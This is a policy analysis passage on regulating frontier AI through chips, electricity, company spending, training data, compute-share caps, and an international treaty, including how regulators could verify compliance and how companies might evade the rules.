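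Three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. Epoch AI estimates their power at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of the rack space is in use. Cottier and Bye estimate from Huawei's chip sales that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal in computing capacity to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the confidence interval for Horinger is equivalent to 3% to 12% of its capacity.

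Horinger's less efficient chips account for some of the difference. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent of capacity, while B200s would use about 0.84. Filling its three buildings with B200s would therefore raise its capacity about 2.5-fold, but only to 18% of Colossus 2's.

Horinger also draws much less power than Colossus 2 probably does, and the reason seems to be a shortage of chips rather than electricity. The site had taken about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all 907,000 chips sold would need only 1.4 gigawatts, a fifth of the capacity planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Export controls stop Chinese developers from legally making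 up the shortfall with Nvidia's best chips.

Inefficient chips are less of a disadvantage where power is cheap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's CloudMatrix system outperforms a leading Nvidia system while using four times the power, and electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, electricity for the H100 run would cost about $5.4 million, compared with about $139 million to rent the chips at $2 an hour. Using chips that needed 2.5 times as much power would add only about $8 million to the electricity bill.

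The number of chips a country can run is the smaller of the number it has and the number it can power. Suppose a region has 1,000 megawatts to spare but chips that need only 170. Halving its power supply would not affect its AI developers, while halving its chips would halve their computing capacity. An international cap on megawatts could therefore restrain American companies immediately but Chinese ones only after Huawei had made many more chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites reports of a site of about one gigawatt that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Filling it would take roughly half a million or more chips like Horinger's.

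Electricity use can reveal data centres whether or not power is scarce, since running chips give off heat. Epoch AI could estimate Horinger's size from outside because of that heat.

### What power readings cannot show

Even a perfect meter would record only how much energy a site uses and when, which may not be enough to distinguish training from serving users. In a large training run, power use rises and falls because thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together for data. Demand from users should vary more smoothly over the day. But the IEA reports that the load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half the site's rated capacity within a second, and it attributes large, rapid swings to both training and model use.

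Operators also have a business reason to remove the pattern. Sudden swings can disrupt the power supply, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, partly to smooth them. With a battery in between, a utility's meter would show a fairly steady load. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of the run generating answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption when a government is trying to hide that work. Classification might be feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code, because they could then learn what each kind of work looks like on that hardware.

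A power reading doesn't show which model is running. If a site uses 45 megawatts for 90 days, its chips might have been training a dangerous new model or answering questions with an old one that a regulator had already approved. Workload records and inspections could show which, but they require the operator's cooperation.

Finding out who rents the chips is just as hard from outside. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' agreements with cloud providers are often secret, so it sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it. At a one-gigawatt data centre with many customers, the H100 run would use only 4.5% of the power, which is well within the error of a satellite estimate. A customer that rented the whole site could finish the same run in about four days.

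A government could instead require the operator of any AI site above, say, 10 megawatts to register and to name its large customers. Every 90-day run at California's threshold in the table would need more than 10 megawatts if done at a single site. But a developer who split the H100 run across 100 sites would need only 450 kilowatts at each, not much more than a large supermarket uses.

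## Spending, company size and data

A training run split across 100 sites is hard to spot from its electricity use, but one company still pays for all of it. Entity-based triggers make use of this by placing duties on a company because of its revenue, spending or activities, regardless of the characteristics of its individual models.

Such triggers are common in American law. For example, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from federal record-keeping duties, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail for treating AI developers the same way. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. A bank's products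 change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, which is why many of the rules apply to the bank as a whole.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they leave open whether the duties should be light, such as publishing test results, or as heavy as those on nuclear power plants.

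### Size tests in current laws and bills

California's SB 53 adds a $500 million revenue test to its compute threshold, counting the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. In March 2026, New York's legislators replaced their own law's cost test and its clause on distilled models with California's wording, which Illinois also matches, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York requires the companies it covers to register by 1 January 2027.

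The federal FRONTIER Act added a spending test. The figures below for that bill come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Trahan and describe the version introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised.

| Law or proposal | Size test | Must the company also have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Yes |
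| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | AI research and development above $1 billion in a year | No |

Bargaining heavily influenced the dollar amounts. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The change moved a developer with $300 million in revenue from the heavier duties to the lighter ones. As part of its yearly review, the California Department of Technology considers whether the revenue test still identifies "well-resourced" developers.

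### What one training run costs

A run at California's threshold takes 69 million H100 chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run at the European threshold costs a tenth as much.

Whether a training run meets a cost threshold depends on chip rental prices as well as on the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1.44, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $100 million, and any further fall would have taken it outside the bill.

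These sums are small next to what a leading developer spends in a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in a single year, apparently 2024. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would have been less than 3% of that. Budgets in 2026 are probably much larger. If Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, then Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $20 billion. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy the whole site for two and a half days and make up 0.7% of that bill, while a 10²⁷ FLOP run would make up about 7%.

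Most of the rest goes to serving customers, experiments, failed runs, and generating data for later models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if regulators count only the final run, or leave out discarded branches and repeated work, developers can hide much of their development. A test of total spending is less open to this problem, because a failed experiment costs as much per chip-hour as a successful one.

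### What a rule about single models misses

Suppose a developer trains ten models in a year with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. None crosses California's threshold, but together they cost $1.25 billion, enough to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test even without counting experiments. The developer might also run many small models as a team of agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute.

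Models can also be more dangerous in combination. In another of their examples, a company has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may be alarming alone, but the agent could use the weaker model.

Duties that begin at release also do not cover internal use, such as a company keeping its best model to trade on financial markets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside auditors examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

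Some risks have little to do with the properties of any model. If a spy steals a training method that cuts the compute needed by two-thirds, every unmonitored cluster in the spy's country becomes three times as useful for training. Or a company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A rule about companies can address both cases, which a rule about models would not cover, by requiring companies to protect their methods and vet their staff.

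Company-wide coverage also avoids two problems with capability thresholds. A developer whose duties depend on finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for it, but a company that is covered anyway loses less by testing. It can also report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using, so nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

California's law gets few of these benefits. Its revenue test applies to the company, but its duties concern only frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the safety framework and the summaries of internal risk to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, neither duty covers them, however large Anthropic is. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which one model above the threshold would bring in the whole company, and the duties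 would then cover all its risky activities.

### Whether a spending test would last

A spending test would need to change less often than a test of models if the leading companies stay the same while their models change. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. The group is probably still small, since few companies can afford to spend billions of dollars a year. The number of models is growing much faster. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If ten companies made all 200, a regulator would supervise ten companies with about 20 such models each.

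Caputo (2025) doubted that this concentration would last, because regulators could focus on a few large companies only while pretraining took so many resources, and there were signs that pretraining runs would stop getting larger. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before, so pretraining still matters. A spending test would in any case also count the money that now goes to reinforcement learning.

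The link between spending and danger is less stable. If every year the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute, matching the capability of today's $140 million run would cost about $36 million next year and $9 million the year after. A fixed spending threshold would still cover the companies with the most advanced models, but not everyone who could build a model as dangerous as today's. If budgets grow, it would also cover companies well behind the frontier. Covering them unnecessarily would use up money and officials' time, but it would not leave a dangerous model unwatched.

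Frontier companies would find it hard to escape the test by changing their behaviour. A developer that spends $8 billion a year will not cut back to $1 billion to avoid some reports, because it would lose its place in the market. One that spends $1.05 billion might cut back, or might change its accounts instead. Suppose a cloud company lends its AI subsidiary 60,000 H100s for a year without charge. The subsidiary reports no cost for chips that would have cost just over $1 billion to rent. The law therefore has to value borrowed chips at market prices.

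A company could also divide its research among several smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that any attempt would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both combine the figures for affiliates. But SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so a rich investor without control could still pay for research at a company that stays below the threshold.

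A fall in investment would be a harder test. OpenAI spent an estimated 150% or so of its revenue on research in 2024, so it depended on investors. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) tests whether OpenAI and Anthropic could justify their valuations, and the smallest market it uses is $2 trillion of AI spending a year in 2036. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts about half that for 2026. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but investors are clearly counting on a lot of growth.

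Suppose growth disappoints, and a developer that has spent $4 billion a year for two years cuts its spending to $200 million a year but keeps its models. If the test is whether it spent $1 billion in the previous calendar year, it would no longer be covered from the start of the fourth year. A test of $1 billion over 36 months, like the FRONTIER Act's, would keep it covered until late in the fifth. A crash would probably also make chips cheaper, and a given budget buys twice as much compute at $1 per chip-hour as at $2. Regulators should therefore use a long look-back period and be free to lower the threshold. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

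### Small firms, states and laboratories with nothing to sell

*More on SB 53* objects that a company's revenue has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is, and that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. Revenue also does little to distinguish AI developers from other companies. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, so finding the AI developers depends almost entirely on the compute threshold.

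The start-up in this objection would need about $140 million for one run, which few start-ups have. It would still have to give California a basic transparency report and reports of critical safety incidents. A much cheaper model is the bigger worry. At $2 per chip-hour, the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind DeepSeek's R1 would cost about $5.6 million, and no size test in the table would cover a company that spent only that. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier, rules for large companies would still be necessary but no longer enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest heavy public investment in making infrastructure harder to attack, partly using frontier models.

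A laboratory with plenty of money and no products is easier to cover. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the FRONTIER Act's top tier requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $4 billion a year for three years and sold nothing would owe only the basic duties of a frontier developer. King would change "and" to "or", so that passing either threshold is enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause ignores revenue, so it would already cover this laboratory. These fixes suggest that spending is a much better anchor than revenue, because revenue measures how well a company sells its models rather than its capacity to develop new ones.

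State programmes are out of reach for different reasons. A military laboratory has no revenue, its budget may be secret, and no American statute binds a foreign government. Even within the United States, SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A legislature could require its own agencies to follow the same safety rules as companies, and could cover contractors through their spending. For foreign programmes, inspectors would have to rely on chips, electricity and agreements between governments.

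### Whether size rules protect large companies

Size tests are supposed to spare small companies, and a press release for the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Obernolte's office quotes one sponsor praising the Act for leaving start-ups alone. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small developers, so a rule that applied to everyone would favour the largest. A size test removes much of that advantage.

*More on SB 53* raises the concern that a company just below a threshold has a reason to stop growing, which would leave the largest companies with fewer challengers. Some French firms stay at 49 employees to avoid the rules that start at 50. Similarly, a company that spends $990 million might put off a $20 million project if the project would also bring a $5 million audit.

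Tiers make the increase in duties at each threshold smaller. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. A legislature could also give companies a year's notice after they first cross a threshold. Companies would still have some reason to avoid crossing one, but that seems a minor drawback compared with auditing every start-up or exempting the leading developers.

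### How much text is left

Data is the input that looks most like a fixed natural resource. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives similar dates. When developers have five times as much compute, they usually get the best result by making both the model and its training data about 2.2 times larger (the square root of five). DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the largest datasets grow 2.2-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens after about 3.7 years, in autumn 2028. A stock of 100 trillion would last until spring 2027 and one of 1,000 trillion until early 2030, so a tenfold error in the estimated stock moves the date by less than three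 years.

Running out of text would slow one kind of progress, but the supply of text is not a useful threshold for regulators. Everyone who can copy the public web faces the same limit, so it does not separate dangerous developers from harmless ones. The number of training tokens is also a poor measure of ability. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, about the same number as DeepSeek-V3, but it is far weaker because it has far fewer weights.

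Developers also have ways around the limit. They can train on the same text several times, use images and video, or have models write new text. In reinforcement learning, they need problems with checkable answers, and the model then produces most of the text. In the earlier example, a model made 64 attempts at each of a million problems and wrote 1.28 trillion tokens. If each problem is 500 tokens long, the problems total only 0.5 billion tokens. The dataset size a regulator reports could therefore differ about 2,600-fold depending on whether it counts the attempts or only the problems. It would do better to count the compute that produced the attempts, or the money spent on that compute.

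Developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and grade the answers. If 10,000 problems take an expert five hours each at $100 an hour, the set costs $5 million. That is much less than a $140 million training run, but the set may give a model a skill that more web text would not. A spending test counts these purchases because they leave invoices.

### Withholding data and disclosing it

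Governments can do little to withhold general text because it is easy to copy and hard to detect, as the low grades from Sastry and colleagues suggest. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's training data would take up about 60 terabytes and fit on three large hard drives.

Much specialised data, by contrast, has never been public. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that data in fields such as medicine and law is often highly confidential, and that the organisations holding it usually cannot afford to build their own foundation models, so a developer has to ask them for it. The same could be true of unpublished results on what makes a virus spread more easily. A government could require laboratories to keep such results in secure databases, license the people who use them, and record any use in training. This would cover only hazards that someone can name in advance,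 and a single leak would permanently defeat it. But unlike a test of company size, it could make a small, cheap model less dangerous.

Disclosure rules require less. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, on a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. This applies even to models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must state the broad size of the dataset, the main public collections, the websites that supplied the most text, and whether it used synthetic data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, but a safety regulator can use it too. Specialised biological data would be a reason to test a model that falls below every compute threshold, and text from another company's model suggests distillation.

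The developer publishes the summary when the model goes on the market, which is too late to trigger any duty before training, and a model kept for internal use doesn't need a summary. A regulator that already supervises a company because of its spending could ask for the same information earlier and in private. For example, it could require notice before the company trains a model of any size on unpublished data about dangerous pathogens.

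## Limits on how computing power is used

A regulator that supervises a whole company can also limit what the company does with its chips. A compute-share cap limits the fraction of a company's compute that can go towards making AI more capable. The company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research, or leave it idle.

A cap on the share of a company's chips used for AI development covers the experiments, failed runs and distillation that a threshold on a single training run leaves out, as would a limit based on chip count or total spending. Better methods can make a FLOP threshold obsolete, but they don't affect this cap in the same way, because 20% of a company's chips is still 20% when each chip achieves three times as much. However, regulators can't tell from a share which companies deserve attention, so a law needs another test, such as spending, to choose them.

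### From a log of every job to a published total

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a detailed design for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances.

A company would begin by logging every job on its chips, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the code, the datasets, and any AI agent that started the job. For an answer to a customer, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the text is later used for training. When employees or agents use a model internally, the company would link that use to any research jobs they launch with it. An auditor could then trace a chain of experiments back to its source, even if agents started most of them.

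The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion can greatly change the result. Suppose 20,000 B200s, each worth 2.5 H100s, do research while 50,000 H100s serve customers. Research then uses 29% of the chips but half of the compute. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would next separate capabilities work from everything else. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use the other internal categories to make its models much better. Their example of a company without pacing looks like this:

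| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% |
| Other service to customers | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The company would publish these totals, perhaps every two weeks, and explain its methods and likely errors. It would also pick about 30 of its non-capabilities projects at random, weighted by the compute they use, and describe them. If 5% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, there would be a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that at least one description concerned a mislabelled project, and a 95% chance over two reports. This helps only if readers can recognise capabilities work from an honest description.

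An outside auditor would check each disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later in a document that carries real legal liability, such as a financial report. They expect chief executives and boards to investigate their own figures much more thoroughly if a false one could land them in court.

### What a cut from 66% to 20% would do

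In this example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, including compute for serving customers when that feeds into training. With pacing, capabilities work takes 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. That is 3.3 times less compute for capabilities work, but progress would probably slow by a smaller factor.

In Tadepalli's model, research progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. As a rough estimate, cutting compute 3.3-fold would slow progress to 58% of its former pace if research labour stayed the same. But AI now does part of that labour, and it runs on the same chips. If effective labour also fell 3.3-fold, the pace would drop to 30%. The actual pace would depend on how much of the work people still do.

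The effect would also wear off, because a cap on the share doesn't stop total compute from growing. If a company's total compute doubled every seven months, as the record for compute at a single site has, 20% of its compute after a year would equal 66% of its original total. A regulator could prevent this by regularly lowering the percentage or by also capping chip-hours.

A share cap also does not rule out any particular training run. A company with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about the capacity of Colossus 2, could use 240,000 of them for research. At 40% of full speed, they would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. The cap limits how many such runs and experiments the company can do in a year.

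*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier set of proposals that Dean and Larsen helped to write, used minimum shares instead of a maximum. It suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, which would leave 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and outputs from the 25%. They would have little reason to include a valuable new training method in that share, because their rivals could read it.

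Lifland and colleagues also considered making companies wait, say, nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, the newest model could handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as the best one available for research. Such a delay is easier to explain than a share cap, but an auditor still has to know which uses of a model count as AI research. The simplest of their options, a temporary pause, would require all compute to go to outside customers.

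### How much a 6% audit error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. This estimate is for a proposed system, so it depends on companies accepting the measures and on the measures working as intended.

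If an audit's error is 6% of total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, almost a third more than the limit. Most of the slowdown would remain, since the company would still be far below 66%. But at a company with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, 6% is 72,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 40 days. An audit with this error might therefore be good enough for pacing but useless for enforcing a ban on large runs.

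### California's proposals

California has moved towards limits of this kind. Its report of 18 November recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Read literally, that definition would cover very little, because a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step, even if AI did almost all of the work. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

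A bill followed in early December. Senator Josh Becker's official page *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, dated 4 December, announces it without stating any limits. The terms come from press reports, which say that Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the bill on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls it the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, while KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Safety Act.

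According to Focal News, the bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. It would also cap the share of compute used for recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the law would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them. The cost of the evaluations was still undecided.

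A day later, the same outlet, Focal News, described a weaker mechanism in *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The emergency office could set limits only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require that a percentage of compute go toward reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models. If this version is right, the compute cap would not apply until officials had judged AI's capabilities, with the measurement problems that involves.

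Quarterly reviews would be frequent for legislation, but a company whose compute doubled every seven months would still grow its compute by 35% between reviews. To hold the company's research compute constant, officials would have to lower a 20% cap to about 15% at the first review and 11% at the second.

Focal News also reports on a bill from Senator Jerry McNerney that would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 unless it had an urgency clause.

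### A treaty that stops large training runs

A state or national cap leaves developers in other countries free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone, arguing that Chinese companies would also slow down because they would have less capable American models to distil from and fewer new methods to steal. Both groups ultimately want an international agreement.

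The proposal from Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is much stricter than a share cap. They fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

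| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in a monitored facility |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal under this limit. Companies could keep serving their existing models, which is the main way the proposal tries to limit the burden it imposes.

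Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. So someone who secretly used a permitted cluster to break the upper limit would have to run it for years or use many more clusters.

Governments would have to find the chips that companies already own before they could move them into monitored sites. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, and information from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would also track new chips from the factory onward.

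### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a monitored site would have to show that nobody was running a prohibited job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which the operator declares what every chip did and inspectors confirm enough of the declarations that the unconfirmed chip time is too short for a violation.

The share of chip-hours that inspectors must account for depends heavily on the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million of them, so inspectors could rule one out at that site by confirming that about 21% of the hours went to other uses. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 0.69 million, so they would have to confirm more than 99%. A limit that low makes the treaty safer but requires nearly complete knowledge of what each data centre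 does.

Inspectors could check a declaration by repeating part of the job and comparing the results, but the two governments would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak the code, which the report calls "a tall order". Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. A group serving users might send out 100,000 tokens a second, or about 0.4 megabytes, so a link that carries 1 megabyte a second would not slow the service. But a group helping to train a 200-billion-parameter model would need more than four and a half days over the same link for each 400-gigabyte exchange with the other groups.

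A more ambitious option is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would check the chip's memory against the declared job without revealing the contents. The report estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but most of the methods it reviewed needed years of more research. A company or government could also subvert the monitoring, so inspectors could not rely on any single check.

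The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants this preparation to start before any treaty exists. It recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent for such a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium in civilian plants and sends inspectors to check those accounts against the material on site. Like these materials, chips are hard to make and pass through a few large factories. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI proposal, cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

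The comparison between AI compute and nuclear material is weakest on the quantity to control. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure based on physics. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by a cautious estimate, has fallen threefold a year. If the plutonium figure fell that fast, less than 1 kilogram would be enough after two years, and inspectors would have to recount material they had already dismissed as harmless.

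Inspectors can also distinguish civilian from military uses more easily for uranium than for AI chips. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference with an instrument. An AI chip, by contrast, can serve customers and train a prohibited model on the same day. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards by wiping surfaces, whereas a chip retains no such trace of past work. A treaty on AI would therefore depend heavily on logs and continuous monitoring.

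Disarmament would be harder still because no one knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, whereas two governments can watch a technician take a warhead apart. Barnett points out that ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines, and that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. An AI treaty therefore has to take effect before a dangerous model exists, while the START treaties limited weapons that both sides already had.

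Inspections of declared sites can miss a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq pursued one in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited the facilities it had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors similar powers from the start, because 10,000 chips are easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

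### What governments could no longer undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies 15 events that would end governments' ability to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. The paper sorts the events into four groups and grades how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Subverted monitoring | Untracked existing chips, untracked new production | |
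| Weaker training thresholds | | Training across many sites, failed limits on research | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Development, public release, release of models that can run on their own |
| Lost political support | Company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement | Dependence on AI, changes in world politics | |

These grades are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern makes sense. Governments can reverse decisions on inspections or penalties, but they cannot retract a file that thousands of people have downloaded or make people forget a better training method.

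The events also make one another worse. Untracked chips matter more when better methods let a small cluster do the work of a large one. If the weights of a dangerous model leaked, governments would have to control every machine that could run it, not just those that could train it. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty could hold one of today's largest open models.

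Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. The paper recommends measures short of a halt, including chips that work only if their location is verified, and cloud access for small buyers instead of direct sales. Governments would require companies to report incidents and their chip stocks, and would keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to cooperate later.

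This argument for acting early is persuasive for cheap steps such as chip records, which would also be useful for several other purposes, but weaker for expensive ones. If no evidence could show that the window was still open, the same reasoning would support immediate restrictions in any year. Barnett also helped design the treaty that the paper uses as its model, so the paper is not an independent test of whether that treaty would work.

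### Why the treaty also restricts research

Hardware controls would only delay AI progress. Barnett writes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain progress for more than a few months, because developers could keep improving their models without larger training runs.

According to the formula for the life of an input rule, restrictions on research could make the rule last much longer. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which leaves a margin of about 500-fold. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year and nobody combined clusters, the margin would last 5.7 years. If it fell 27-fold a year, as it might with AI speeding up research, the margin would last less than two years. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to 1.2-fold a year, the margin would last 34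 years. No plausible improvement in tracking chips would have as large an effect.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training across many small clusters. Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI, so others might notice if a state recruited several of them into a secret programme.

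Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to open their classified programmes. Frontier companies still publish work on training over many sites, and the American government's failure to suppress the RSA algorithm in the 1970s suggests that such research is hard to suppress. Inspectors would also face the classification problem that Dean and Larsen describe. For example, a way to train a medical model with less data might improve every other model.

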